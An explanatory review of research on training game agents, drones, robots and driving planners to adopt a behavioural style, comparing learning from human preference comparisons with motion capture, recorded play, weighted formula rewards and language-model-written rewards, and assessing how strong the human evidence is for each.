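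## What has been shown with real people, in games, on robots and in driving?

A full test of the 2021 proposal would start with a competent agent, train it on a designer's own comparisons, and have other people judge the old and new behaviour without knowing which was which. Researchers have mostly tested these parts separately. A game study and a driving study fine-tuned competent agents without human comparisons, while experiments with drones and a simulated running robot used human comparisons to train agents from scratch.

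### Choosing a route in a commercial game

The game study, *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models* (Jelley, Cao and colleagues, 2024), used *Bleeding Edge*, the same game as Microsoft Research's earlier wall-scraping demonstration. It applied the procedure used to turn a language model into a chatbot. Sam Devlin co-wrote both this paper and the 2021 proposal.

The agent sees only the picture on the screen, ten times a second, and operates the buttons and joysticks of a game controller. At the start of a match, each player appears at one of four points on a small island and runs to one of three jumppads, which throw players onto different parts of the main map. A good run takes about ten seconds. Human players use all three jumppads, and the researchers wanted an agent that always used the same one. They trained it in five stages:

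1. A network with 103 million parameters learned to imitate 9,875 hours of recorded human play. This base agent reached a jumppad in 56% of 1,000 test runs, while random exploration never did.
2. The network continued its imitation training on 300 successful runs, 100 for each jumppad. Its success rate rose to 89%, and it used the three jumppads more evenly.
3. The researchers recorded 1,000 runs of this agent, and a program compared them. The program ranked runs to the chosen jumppad first, runs to another jumppad second and failed runs last. Within each group it preferred shorter runs.
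4. A reward network learned to predict the program's choices, giving each whole run a single score.
5. The agent trained for another 9,600 runs, about a day of real-time play, with this score as its only reward.

The agent learned to reach the left jumppad consistently when that was the target, whether the reward network had learned from 100 comparisons or 500,000. When the target was the right jumppad, the agent reached it in only about 40% of runs after a day of training.

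The difference came from the agent's earlier habits. Its runs to the left jumppad had started about equally often from all four points, but only 1% of its runs to the right jumppad had started from the right-hand side. Half of all runs started on that side, and the agent almost never reached the right jumppad from there, so it had very few successes to learn from. The second stage contributed by making the agent more reliable but less varied. When the researchers skipped that stage, the agent learned the two targets more evenly, but its final success rate was lower.

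They solved the problem by adding a step before the fifth stage, in which the agent imitated the 20% of recorded runs that the reward network scored highest. This made the wanted behaviour more common before reinforcement learning began. The agent then learned the right-hand target fully within the same day. A studio could use this step for any style that the base agent shows only occasionally, without asking the designer for more answers.

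The study also supports reusing the agent's own network to learn the reward. A reward network that took the agent's internal features as input predicted over 90% of new comparisons after learning from about 100. Versions with random features did worse at every dataset size.

However, these 100 comparisons are not equivalent to 100 separate questions to a designer, because many of the answers followed from the others. The program compared every pair in a set of runs. Just 15 runs produce 105 pairs, but a complete ranking of those runs contains only $\log_2(15!) \approx 40$ bits.

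A program made all the judgements in this experiment, and Jelley and colleagues warn that a real designer's answers may contain errors. The program preferred runs that ended at a particular destination, which can be checked in one line of code. It also favoured fast, successful runs, so the agent learned the task and the preference together from its answers. The experiment shows that the training procedure works in a real game with only the screen as input, but it doesn't test whether a designer could use it to make a character move more gracefully.

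### Teaching a driving planner to be aggressive

Li, Ren and colleagues (2025) used data from the carmaker Li Auto in *Finetuning Generative Trajectory Model with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Their planner takes camera images, laser measurements and the car's recent movements, and proposes paths for the next four seconds. It was already competent from learning on up to six million samples of ordinary driving when the researchers fine-tuned it towards an aggressive style.

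The training clips were selected using rules rather than human comparisons. The researchers first sorted takeovers, in which a human driver takes control from the automated system, into six classes, such as "too conservative". This helped them find situations where driving style matters, such as when a cyclist is blocking the lane. Rules then picked out the moments when the driver changed speed or direction, and people checked a random sample. The resulting dataset contained 4,489 clips of aggressive driving, of which 3,835 were used for training.

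The reward for a planned path was its closeness to the path the human driver had taken:

$$R = -0.5\, d_{\text{average}} - 0.5\, d_{\text{final}}$$

The first term penalises the average distance between the two paths, and the second the distance between their end points. The planner generated eight paths for each scene, and training made those with above-average rewards more likely. An additional loss encouraged the planner to keep producing its original paths. The human feedback therefore consisted of selected demonstrations, although the paper's title refers to the method usually associated with comparisons.

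Li and colleagues compared this method with supervised fine-tuning, which continued the planner's original imitation training on the aggressive clips. The table shows how far the planned paths were from the human ones, so lower numbers are better. "Best path" is the distance for the closest path the planner generated for a scene, and "all paths" is the average over all the paths it generated.

| Test clips and training | Average error, best path | Average error, all paths | Final error, best path | Final error, all paths |
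|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive, no fine-tuning | 0.77 | 1.49 | 2.03 | 4.06 |
| Aggressive, supervised | 0.73 | 1.25 | 1.83 | 3.24 |
| Aggressive, reinforcement learning | 0.88 | 1.12 | 2.23 | 2.92 |
| Ordinary, no fine-tuning | 0.37 | 1.04 | 0.81 | 2.66 |
| Ordinary, supervised | 0.69 | 1.23 | 1.75 | 3.13 |
| Ordinary, reinforcement learning | 0.58 | 0.91 | 1.40 | 2.28 |

On the aggressive clips, supervised fine-tuning gave the lowest errors for the best path. Reinforcement learning increased these errors but gave the lowest errors averaged over all paths, probably because it made the paths more alike. For example, if a driver overtook a cyclist, a planner that proposes ten rough overtakes would have a lower average error than one that proposes nine ways of waiting and one perfect overtake, but its best path would be worse. A car can follow only one path, so the best-path figures matter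 only if the car can tell which path is best.

Giving more weight to the loss that preserves the original behaviour reduced this side effect. At a hundred times the weight used in the main experiment, reinforcement learning reduced all four errors on the aggressive clips compared with the original planner, and the paths stayed as varied as before. The best path from supervised fine-tuning was still better than the best path from reinforcement learning.

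The researchers point out that these distances measure aggression poorly, because a car can overtake as requested on a path far from the recorded one. They therefore asked five professional annotators, who regularly label driving styles, to compare the planners on 199 scenes without knowing which planner had produced each path. The annotators rated the reinforcement-learning planner as better than or equal to the original in 75% of cases, and the supervised planner in 65%.

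The blind test is a strength, but the score counts ties as successes, so two identical planners would both get 100%. The annotators preferred the original planner in about 25% and 35% of cases, but the score doesn't measure how often the fine-tuned planners looked more aggressive. The researchers had also picked scenes where the original planner clearly missed the wanted style, which left more room for improvement than an ordinary drive would.

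The effect on the driving task is uncertain. On ordinary clips, reinforcement learning lowered the average errors but raised the best-path errors. No car drove the fine-tuned paths. In one example, the fine-tuned planner crossed into the opposite lane to pass people on the road, although another vehicle was in that lane. The paper reports a strong safety score on a public benchmark, but the planner tested there had not been pre-trained on Li Auto's data, so the score doesn't show how safe the aggressive version was.

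Other driving studies have asked people to judge the finished style. In *Driving Like Yourself* (2026), 50 participants preferred a personalised planner to a baseline on two routes. On the study's measure of similarity to a driver's style, a version trained by preference learning scored 0.680, about the same as plain imitation (0.681) and below the study's own method (0.706). In *Drive My Way* (2026), people rated driving produced under different style instructions for the same scene, and the study's planner did better than two others.

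*Exploiting Prior Knowledge in Preferential Learning of Individualized Autonomous Vehicle Driving Styles* (2025) used real driving data, but its preferences came from a simulated judge rather than from the drivers. The researchers told drivers to drive either comfortably or quickly, recorded 22 laps of a test track, and built the judge from those laps.

### Acrobatic drones

In Merk and colleagues' experiment, a drone had to fly continuous vertical loops. One person made the comparisons, giving 1,000 usable answers. Judging and training together took 4 hours and 43 minutes. The same person also chose which version of the policy to fly.

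The drone first explored unfamiliar states, as in PEBBLE, and then learned the whole manoeuvre from human comparisons, without a task reward. Its success shows that these comparisons can teach a difficult physical skill, which is harder in one respect than adding a style to an agent that is already competent. But the drone had no existing skill to lose, so the experiment can't show whether an agent stays competent while its style changes.

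The policy flew the loops on a real 220-gram drone without further training. The annotator then taught a second policy a vertical figure of eight, using the same settings and no hand-written reward, and this also worked on the real drone. Three other policies, one trained on a hand-written reward and two on synthetic labels, flew the loops too. The flights therefore show that the human-trained policy works, but not that it looks better than the others, which would require a blind comparison of the flights by other people.

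The same annotator had written the reward for the loops, which added points for moving around a circle and subtracted points for leaving its plane or giving jerky commands. Among the 924 pairs that the annotator did not call a tie, this reward gave the preferred clip the higher score in only 561, or 60.7%, compared with 50% expected by chance. Merk and colleagues conclude that people judge a manoeuvre as a whole, by its smoothness, timing and visual impression, which a sum of separate terms captures badly.

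Part of the disagreement may have other causes. The reward networks disagreed on many of the pairs, and such pairs tend to be close. Each clip lasted only 1.25 seconds, and the annotator could see the shape of the path but not how fast the drone was rotating or how much energy it used. The camera angle also affected what the annotator could see. Repeating some pairs would have shown how much of the disagreement came from the annotator's inconsistency.

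There may also be a problem with the order of the clips. In the published counts, the annotator chose the first clip in 519 of the 924 pairs and the second in 405. If order made no difference, a split this uneven would occur by chance about 1 time in 5,000. The annotator may have slightly favoured the first position, or the software may have put better clips first more often, since some pairs matched a newer clip with an older one. Swapping the clips at random would keep the network from learning something false from either effect.

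### Two people who want different styles

All these studies treat the desired style as a single target, but two designers may disagree about it. If they compare the same pairs of clips and always choose opposite ones, a network trained on all their answers does best by predicting a 50% chance that either clip is preferred. It then scores every clip equally, and the agent learns nothing from either designer.

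LEMUR, the method of Adikari and colleagues, avoids this by training a separate reward network for each judge. It then trains several policies, six in the experiments, each with its own balance between the judges. With two judges, A and B, policy $i$ maximises

$$w_i\, \hat r_A + (1 - w_i)\, \hat r_B$$

where $w_i$ is between 0 and 1. At 1 the policy serves only A, and at 0 only B. The weights start spread out, and the software adjusts them during training to cover the achievable trade-offs. The policies share their stored experience, so each can learn from what the others have tried. At the end, the users choose a policy from the set.

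Suppose a fast run scores 10 with A and 0 with B, a calm walk scores the reverse, and a jog scores 6 with both. The jog has the highest weighted score when $w_i$ is between 0.4 and 0.6, so one of the policies will probably learn it. If the jog scored only 4 with both, it would never have the highest weighted score, because the run or the walk scores at least 5 at every weight. The set can therefore lack a compromise that both designers would accept.

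Two of the researchers tested LEMUR on a simulated running robot, acting as the judges themselves. One wanted fast running and the other wanted calm, low-effort movement. Each answered 200 questions over eight sessions, which took less than 30 minutes per person. They compared 50-step clips, could call a pair equal or skip it, and did not see the robot's true rewards. Like the drone, the robot had learned no task beforehand.

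For comparison, the researchers also trained a separate agent on each judge's answers. The first judge's agent ran with long, bounding strides, and the second judge's agent moved in a low crouch and covered less ground. The researchers say a LEMUR policy trained on both sets of answers balanced the two styles. Their only evidence is pictures of the gaits, with no measurements or outside judges, and they describe the test as a demonstration of feasibility.

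LEMUR had clearer advantages in the main experiments, which used scripted judges, but the scoring favoured methods that produce several policies. For each judge, the researchers counted the best result from any policy in the set. In the example above, a set with only the fast run and the calm walk would score 10 for both judges, although neither policy pleases both. A method that produces one policy has to satisfy both judges with that policy. The fairest comparison was with PbMORL, which also had six policies but pooled the judges' answers in one reward network. LEMUR's policies covered clearly more of the possible trade-offs on a hopping robot, but the difference on the other three tasks was within the variation between runs.

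### Many people and a few rewards

Learning a separate reward for each person becomes impractical with dozens of people, because each person gives too few answers and every resulting policy needs testing. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) proposes PREC, a method that sorts people into a few groups and learns one reward per group. The paper's example is powered exoskeletons, where American rules for medical devices would make it costly to validate a different policy for every patient.

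In PREC, people label each clip good or bad instead of comparing clips. A network first learns to predict how the robot's state will change after each action, which needs no labels and gives all groups a shared description of movement. The software then alternates between assigning each person to the group whose reward best explains that person's labels and retraining each group's reward on its members' labels. Retraining also gives a small weight to labels from people outside the group, so that a group with only two or three members does not fit its reward to those members' mistakes.

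The assignment uses the probability of all of a person's labels under each group's reward. If the groups are equally likely beforehand, the probability that person $i$ belongs to group $k$ is

$$\gamma_{ik} = \frac{L_{ik}}{\sum_j L_{ij}}$$

where $L_{ik}$ is the product of the probabilities that group $k$'s reward gives to each of the person's labels. Suppose one reward gives each label a probability of 0.7 and another gives it 0.6. After five labels, the person belongs to the first group with a probability of 68%. After 50 labels it is over 99.9%, because the small differences multiply.

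Good and bad labels also give the scores a meaningful zero point, which comparisons do not. In PREC, a clip with an average score of zero is equally likely to be good or bad. However, people have to keep the same standard from clip to clip.

The tests of PREC used 30 simulated users, who gave 50 or 100 labels each. Dividing the users into three or five groups, each with its own policy, served them better than either one shared policy or a separate policy for each user. This held for the average user, for the worst-off 30%, and on a measure that penalises inequality. The pattern mostly persisted when 16% or 28% of the labels were altered. Much of the benefit comes from pooling labels. With five equal groups and 50 labels per person, each group's reward is learned from about 300 labels.

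The simulated users differed only in how they weighted three measurements, such as posture and energy use. Real people who disagree about what looks menacing may focus on entirely different things, and some may change their minds. The policies also started untrained. PREC has not yet shown that real opinions about style fall into a few groups, and it lists real preferences and physical robots as the next step.

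### Tests with outside participants

Several recent studies recruited people to use or test preference-learning methods. These studies help show how people judge clips, but none had a designer work on their own character.

In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared pairs of clips, each shown with its true total reward. In pairs like the one the paper illustrates, most still preferred the clip with the lower reward, because efficient movement can look clumsy or indirect. This supports the idea that the task reward misses something people care about. However, the volunteers were told to avoid ties and to use the displayed reward when unsure, so some of their choices probably reflect that number rather than their own preferences.

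Other studies gave participants a standard to apply. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) recruited ten people with at least a year of experience in reinforcement learning and told them which measurement of the robot to compare and how to break ties. The researchers could then count mistakes, but the answers do not reflect anyone's taste. Participants found comparing pairs easier than comparing groups of clips. In *CRED* (2026), participants answered six comparisons per task, and the researchers checked the learned rewards against a known one. Participants found the pairs CRED chose easier to judge than those from the other methods.

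*Improving through Interaction* (2026) studied something closer to style. Its 14 participants ranked the gestures of Blossom, a small social robot, by how well they expressed happiness, sadness or anger. They also ranked the ways a robot arm handed over objects. Each person tried three learning algorithms and reported how easy they were to use and how much the robot seemed to adapt. These reports describe the experience of teaching the robot. Testing whether it had learned to look angry would require showing its gestures to people who had not taught it.

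The wording of the questions can also affect the answers. A driving survey in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) avoided labels such as "first" and "left", which might favour one option. It also asked people how confident they were and why they had chosen a clip. In a game studio, such reasons could reveal a shortcut the designer has not noticed.

*Self-correcting Reward Shaping via Language Models for Reinforcement Learning Agents in Games* (2025) repeats the claim that preferences let game designers with little knowledge of reinforcement learning shape an agent. This is plausible because volunteers without that knowledge can compare clips. But a designer also has to wait for training, notice when the agent exploits the reward and decide when to stop, and short studies with fixed questions do not test these parts of the job.

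### How strong is the human evidence?

The table shows where the training answers came from and how the researchers checked the result. It includes two earlier studies that started with competent agents.

| Study | Competent start | Source of training answers | Check of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Research, navigation | Yes | Not reported | Measured distance from walls |
| Chen and colleagues, pushing a block | Yes | One person | Measured visits to a corner |
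| Jelley and colleagues, game | Yes | Program | Share of runs to the chosen jumppad |
| Li and colleagues, driving | Yes | Selected recordings of human driving | Five annotators in a blind test, and distances |
| Merk and colleagues, drone | No | One person, who also wrote the loop reward | Real flights of a version the annotator chose |
| Adikari and colleagues, running | No | Two of the researchers | The researchers' description of the gaits |
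| Kim and colleagues, PREC | No | 30 simulated users | Scores from the simulated users' own formulas |

Researchers who judge clips for their own experiments know what the method needs. They can recognise a useful clip, skip a confusing one and keep to a single criterion, so their answers are probably more consistent than a newcomer's. Such experiments can show that a method can work, but they are weak evidence of how many answers an ordinary designer would need. With a single annotator, it is also unclear whether anyone else would see the same style in the result.

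Chen and colleagues come closest to the 2021 proposal because they used a competent robot and a person's answers. But the person compared single states instead of video clips, and the preference was to avoid a corner, which is easy to measure. The distance from walls and the choice of jumppad are also easy to measure.

The drone's loops and the two running gaits are better examples of styles that are hard to write down, but the evidence for them consists of flights, pictures and the judgement of the people who trained the agents. Only Li and colleagues ran a blind test, which other studies could easily copy. If annotators reported ties separately and judged randomly chosen scenes, the test would also measure how often people can see the new style.

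## When do other ways of specifying a style work better?

Researchers could have taught many of these styles without comparisons. For example, an engineer can measure the distance from a wall, and a player with a controller can demonstrate a run to the left jumppad. Methods that don't use comparisons start from recordings, measurements or written descriptions. They differ in what a person must supply, which styles they can express, whether the style can change after training, and how well researchers have tested them.

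### Recorded movement

Adversarial motion priors let a designer specify a style by example. Peng, Ma and colleagues developed the method in *AMP* (2021) for animated characters in a physics simulation. The designer supplies motion clips, either from motion capture or from an animator's keyframes. An engineer supplies a simple task reward, such as one for walking to a target. Nobody has to label the clips or decide which one the character should imitate at a given moment.

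A network called the discriminator takes two consecutive states of the body, $s$ and $s'$, and outputs a score $D$. Training pushes this score towards 1 for pairs of states from the recordings and towards −1 for pairs from the agent. The style reward is

$$r_{\text{style}}(s, s') = \max\left[0,\; 1 - 0.25\,(D(s,s') - 1)^2\right]$$

A score of 1 gives a reward of 1, a score of 0 gives 0.75, and a score of −1 gives 0. The agent trains on a weighted sum of this reward and the task reward, and the discriminator keeps training on the agent's new behaviour. Peng and colleagues gave the two rewards equal weight in all their tasks.

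The reward depends on how often the agent already makes a movement. If we ignore an extra term that stabilises training, the best possible discriminator outputs

$$D = \frac{p_{\text{recorded}} - p_{\text{agent}}}{p_{\text{recorded}} + p_{\text{agent}}}$$

where each $p$ is the frequency of the movement. A movement that is twice as common in the recordings as in the agent's behaviour has a score of 1/3 and earns 0.89. One that is half as common has a score of −1/3 and earns 0.56. Once the agent matches the recordings, every movement earns 0.75, so the final discriminator contains little information about the style. A studio that wanted to reuse the style would need to keep the recordings.

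One of the humanoid's styles in these experiments was stealth. The 2021 proposal had used stealth as an example of a style with no obvious formula, but an actor can perform it. However, the discriminator's inputs describe only the body, such as joint angles, speeds, and the positions of the hands and feet. This lets the same style reward serve many tasks, but the method can teach a character only to creep, not to creep along the edge of a building. A new style also requires new clips and more training, which took 30 to 140 hours per policy on 16 processor cores.

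The method also works on a real robot. In *Adversarial Motion Priors Make Good Substitutes for Complex Reward Functions*, Escontrela, Peng and colleagues (2022) derived a style reward from 4.5 seconds of German Shepherd motion capture, adapted to the body of a four-legged robot. They compared it with a hand-written style reward of 13 terms and with no style reward. Without a style reward, the robot moved by vibrating its legs, too violently for the researchers to try it on the real machine. With the dog recordings, it followed speed commands and used less energy, relative to its weight and speed, than with either alternative. It also changed gait as a dog does, pacing at 0.8 metres per second and trotting at 1.7.

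These recordings suited the robot because its body resembles a dog's. Recordings of an actor walking are less useful for a six-legged creature, and Wen and colleagues found that recordings from flat ground can teach a robot the wrong movements for stairs.

### Recorded play

Many styles in games concern decisions more than body movement. A cautious beginner and a speedrunner may use the same character with the same animations. *Online-to-Offline RL for Agent Alignment* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for such styles called ALIGN-GAP. Like the 2021 proposal, it fine-tunes a competent agent, but it gets its comparisons from recordings of human players. It pairs a clip of human play with a clip of the agent and always treats the human clip as preferred, so nobody has to judge the pairs. A transformer reward network learns from these pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss.

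Switching the agent directly to the learned reward often made it forget how to play, so ALIGN-GAP changes the reward in two ways. First, it subtracts the score that the original agent would have earned in the same situations:

$$R_{\text{calibrated}}(\tau) = R(\tau) - R(\tau')$$

Here $R$ is the network's score, τ is a clip of the current agent, and τ′ contains the same states with the original agent's actions. The reward therefore starts at zero and becomes positive where the agent acts more like the recorded players than it used to. Second, the method moves gradually from the task reward to this one:

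$$r = (1 - \alpha)\, r_{\text{task}} + \alpha\, R_{\text{calibrated}}$$

The weight α on the learned reward rises from 0 to 1 during training. By the end, the task reward has no weight, so the agent stays competent only if the learned reward is higher for competent play.

Liu and colleagues report that ALIGN-GAP beat the other fine-tuning methods on 17 of 21 tasks. In 12 of the 21, the "human" players were simulated robots trained on different mixtures of staying upright, moving forward and saving effort. The other nine used recorded Atari play, which an algorithm had sorted into groups of similar games. The method had ten episodes for each style.

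The 17 successes are the tasks where the agent's ordinary game score came closest to that of the recorded players, but an agent can get a similar score without playing in their style. For the robots, the researchers also scored each agent with the reward that had produced the style. By this measure, ALIGN-GAP came closest to the recorded players on 10 of the 12 tasks, which is better evidence that it learned the style.

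In the game Alien, the original agent scored 3,069 on average, while the three groups of recorded games averaged between 460 and 982. After training with ALIGN-GAP, the agent scored between 516 and 1,024. This counts as a success because its scores moved close to the recorded ones, but the agent lost at least two thirds of its points. If the recorded clip always counts as the better one, the agent learns the players' mistakes along with their style. A designer who compares clips can favor cautious play without also rewarding clumsy play.

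The study also provides some evidence that fine-tuning a competent agent works better than starting again. The researchers trained new agents from scratch on the learned reward, using a mixture of recorded and new experience. After one million steps of fine-tuning, ALIGN-GAP scored closer to the recorded players on all 12 robot tasks than a new agent trained for one million steps. It was still closer on 10 of them when the new agent trained for six million steps, the same total as ALIGN-GAP's original training and fine-tuning combined. The two methods also differ in other ways, so the starting point may not explain the whole gap.

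### Measured styles that users can change

If an engineer can write a formula for a style, one agent can learn to show it at many different strengths. Capobianco, van Seijen and colleagues (2026), in *Coachable Agents for Interactive Gameplay*, trained such agents at Sony for the racing game Gran Turismo 7 and the adventure game Horizon Forbidden West. Their reward is

$$r(s,a;\theta) = r_{\text{task}}(s,a) + \sum_{i=1}^{N} \theta_i\, r_{\text{style},i}(s,a)$$

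The numbers $\theta_1, \ldots, \theta_N$ set the strength of each style. The software draws new values at the start of every episode and includes them in the policy's input. The policy learns how to act for each setting, so a user can later change its behaviour by changing these values.

For Horizon Forbidden West, the method also gets more training data from each stored step by recalculating the step's reward under four other random settings, as if the agent had been given those settings. Without this, the win rate and the match with the requested style both fell significantly.

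In Gran Turismo 7, users could ask the agent to save tyres or fuel. This delayed the next pit stop by up to 60% but added two to three seconds to each lap. A negative weight on saving tyres made the car drift, so reversing a simple measurement produced a recognisable style.

In Horizon Forbidden West, the agent fights animal-like machines with a choice of weapons, traps and types of damage. The researchers tested 20 styles in 57,000 battles. The type of damage usually matched the request, and when the user switched from one weapon style to another, the agent took an average of 3.5 steps (0.7 seconds) to follow. Increasing the style weight could make the agent lose more often. When the requested style was hand-to-hand combat, the win rate could fall from almost 100% to 40%.

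The researchers also trained specialist agents for five of the styles. For three of them, the shared agent's win rate and style score were within three percentage points of the specialist's. For damage by electric shock, 56% of the specialist's damage counted towards the request, compared with 41% of the shared agent's, but the specialist won only 71% of its battles, while the shared agent won 99%.

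An agent can be trained across a range of reward weights in one longer run, after which a designer can try any weight in that range immediately. This weakens Microsoft Research's objection that every new weight for a hand-written reward requires retraining. Someone still has to write each reward formula correctly. Capobianco and colleagues, for example, rewarded their agent for removing parts from machines, whether it detached or destroyed them, and it learned to blow them off with explosives.

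In *One Policy, Many Styles*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied how precisely such requests work. They trained simulated humanoids to walk in a style that a user sets by weighting five measured qualities: energy use, arm swing, foot clearance, step width and smoothness. The weights added up to 1 and varied randomly between training episodes.

The researchers compared several points at which to combine the task and the five qualities. The simplest method is the usual weighted sum of rewards. The others keep the objectives separate for longer, then combine either their advantages, as ConsMimic does, or the losses that training minimises. The table shows results from two simulators, with three training runs per version. "Response" is how fast a quality's score rises as its weight increases, and "side effects" is how fast the other four scores change in either direction.

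| Simulator | What the method combines | Response | Side effects | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoMotions | Rewards | 0.454 | 0.285 | 0.761 |
| ProtoMotions | Advantages | 0.232 | 0.108 | 0.409 |
| ProtoMotions | Losses | 0.225 | 0.112 | 0.414 |
| MimicKit | Rewards | 0.510 | 0.402 | 0.870 |
| MimicKit | Advantages | 0.485 | 0.350 | 0.865 |
| MimicKit | Losses | 0.500 | 0.352 | 0.858 |

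A response of 0.454 means that raising a weight from 0.05 to 0.95 raises that quality's score by about 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1. Combining rewards gave the strongest response and the best task performance in both simulators, but also the largest side effects. Some side effects are unavoidable in this test, because raising one weight lowers the other four.

The averages also don't show that some settings barely work. When the method combined advantages in ProtoMotions, foot clearance had a response of 0.575 but smoothness had only 0.009, so a designer who asked for a smoother walk would have seen almost no change.

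Both studies used hand-written measurements, but a reward network trained on comparisons could supply one of the terms. A designer could then teach "menacing" once and adjust its strength afterwards. The clips would have to include very menacing behaviour, because at high settings the agent would visit states that it never reached at low ones.

### Styles described in words

Language models can write a reward function from a description, so the designer doesn't need to know the formula. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) told a language model that the agent should win races while obeying the rules and showing good sportsmanship. In each of four rounds, the model wrote ten reward functions in code, and the software trained agents on five of them. A vision-language model, which can read both text and video, compared every pair of agents. The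 Bradley-Terry model turned these comparisons into a ranking, and one of the researchers commented on the winner. The language model used the comments to write the next reward functions.

The researchers repeated the whole process ten times, and all ten final agents stayed within set limits on collisions and time off the track. Three of them finished higher on average than GT Sophy, Sony's superhuman racing agent, which was trained with a reward that experts designed by hand. The human feedback was only a few sentences long, but when a language model wrote the comments instead, only three of the ten agents stayed within the limits.

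To test the automated judge, the researchers asked ten people who knew the game to compare some of the same pairs. The table shows how often the judgements agreed.

| Judges | Agreement (%) |
|---|---|
| One person and another | 78.5 |
| Model with video and driving data, and people | 74.1 |
| Model with driving data only, and people | 71.5 |
| Model with video only, and people | 63.0 |

When the model had both the video and numbers such as speed and position, it agreed with people almost as often as they agreed with one another. It did much worse with video alone, which is what the people saw. Newer models may read video better, but the model in this test depended on the numbers, so it would have more trouble with a style that people can see in the video but the numbers do not capture well.

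The same system also taught agents to race in reverse and to drift, in one run each. People judged both agents successful, although the researchers do not claim either was the best possible. These styles suit the method because they have common names, and the language model already has some information about what those names mean.

The method saves human time but uses a lot of computing. A full agent took about ten days to train on one graphics processor and a dozen PlayStations. The test agents trained for a fifth as long, so the 20 agents across four rounds would take about 40 days of machine time before the final training began.

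*MAPL* uses a language model, GPT-5-mini, only to make the comparisons that people would otherwise make. The model reads numerical records of a simulated four-legged robot and separately compares how well the robot follows speed commands, how stable it is and how smoothly it moves. A reward network learns a score for each quality, and an engineer sets the weight of each score.

With 500 pairs of trajectories, the learned reward trained robots about as well as an expert's hand-written reward, and better on some of the four terrains. When the model was asked about each quality separately, its answers agreed with the expert's reward in 88% of pairs for speed, 76% for stability and 98% for smoothness. When it was asked a single question about overall quality, they agreed in only 63%, but this was a different test because the answers had to match the expert's whole reward. Human judges might also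 find separate questions easier, but the experiment did not include human judges.

This approach does not replace a designer's judgment, because whoever writes the model's instructions must already have worked out what the style consists of. Here, the instructions were to prefer small differences between actions, little vertical motion and fewer stumbles.

### Training on comparisons without a reward network

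A designer can also keep the comparisons and drop the reward network. Liu and colleagues mention a method of this kind from language models, direct preference optimisation (DPO), by Rafailov and colleagues. It starts from Ziegler and colleagues' formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. With ρ again standing for the base policy, solving that formula for the reward of a run $y$ gives

$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\rho(y)} + c$$

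The constant $c$ is the same for all runs from the same starting point, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry model compares two of them:

$$P[y_1 \succ y_2] = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\rho(y_1)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_2)}{\rho(y_2)}\right]\right)}$$

The software can now adjust the policy itself until this formula fits the designer's answers. The loss is the same cross-entropy as before.

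Suppose the base agent follows the wall in 95% of runs and takes the central path in 5%, and the designer prefers the central path in 95% of comparisons between the two. The fitted policy then takes the central path in 50% of runs with β = 1 and in 95% with β = 0.5.

This avoids training a second network and, more importantly, avoids the reinforcement learning. The policy trains on stored clips, so the game only has to be run again to test the result. For a slow game like the one an engineer described to Jacob and colleagues, this could save weeks.

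The drawback for style is that the agent no longer tries out routes during training. With a reward network, it can try a new route, have it scored, and find out in the environment whether it leads to the goal. DPO learns only from the routes in the judged clips, so if the policy starts to mix two of them, training doesn't check whether the mixture works. The penalty can also lose its effect. If the designer in the example always prefers the central path, the loss keeps falling as the agent's share of central runs approaches 100%, whatever the value of β.

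Balancing the style against a task reward is possible but awkward. If the total reward is the task reward plus $w$ times the style, the formula has to subtract the known difference in task reward between the two runs:

$$P[y_1 \succ y_2] = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-\frac{1}{w}\left[\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\rho(y_1)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_2)}{\rho(y_2)} - \Delta_{\text{task}}\right]\right)}$$

Here $\Delta_{\text{task}}$ is the first run's task reward minus the second's. If the central path lowers the task reward by two points, and both β and $w$ are 1, the agent takes it in 12% of runs instead of half. However, the engineer has to fix $w$ before training. A scheduler like Microsoft's cannot adjust it based on the agent's performance, because the agent does not perform the task during training.

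The constant cancels only if both clips show complete runs from the same starting point, like the paired drives in de Heuvel and colleagues' experiment. The policy must also sample its actions from a probability distribution, because the formula uses those probabilities. DPO therefore suits a designer who has many matched runs, wants a small change and cannot give the agent more time in the game.

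### When are human comparisons the better choice?

The table compares the methods on the four points.

| Method | What a person supplies | Styles it can express | Changing the style after training | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded movement | Clips that suit the agent's body | Ways of moving | New clips and new training | Simulated characters and a real robot |
| Recorded play | A few episodes in the style | Habits and decisions, including mistakes | New recordings and more fine-tuning | Atari recordings, and simulated robots in place of people |
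| Measured styles | A formula for each style | Anything with a reliable formula | Immediate, within the trained range | Two commercial games and simulated humanoids |
| Written descriptions | A description, preferably with comments on the results | Styles that a model can recognise from words | A new description and new training | A racing game and a simulated robot |
| Comparisons without a reward network | Choices between matched runs | Styles visible in the judged runs | New choices and more training on stored clips | Mainly language models |
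| Comparisons with a reward network | Choices between clips | Styles a person can recognise | New choices and more fine-tuning | Few tests with a competent agent and human judges |

If a studio has an actor who can perform a stealthy walk, recording the actor works better. For keeping a character away from walls, it works better to measure the distance and train across a range of weights on it. For drifting or driving in reverse, a written description is a sensible first attempt if the studio can afford the computing.

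Comparisons can also correct the results of these methods. A designer could reject clips in which the agent blows parts off a machine, or prefer recordings of cautious play without the player's mistakes.

Human comparisons work better when a person can recognise a style but cannot demonstrate, measure or name it precisely. In 2017, people could recognise a backflip but could not demonstrate or measure it precisely. It has a name, though, so a language model might now be able to write a reward for it. The drone's loops are a stronger example, because the annotator's own formula for them often did not match the annotator's choices. A six-legged monster that has to look menacing may be another, because no actor has the right body and the designer cannot explain why one clip is frightening and another is not.
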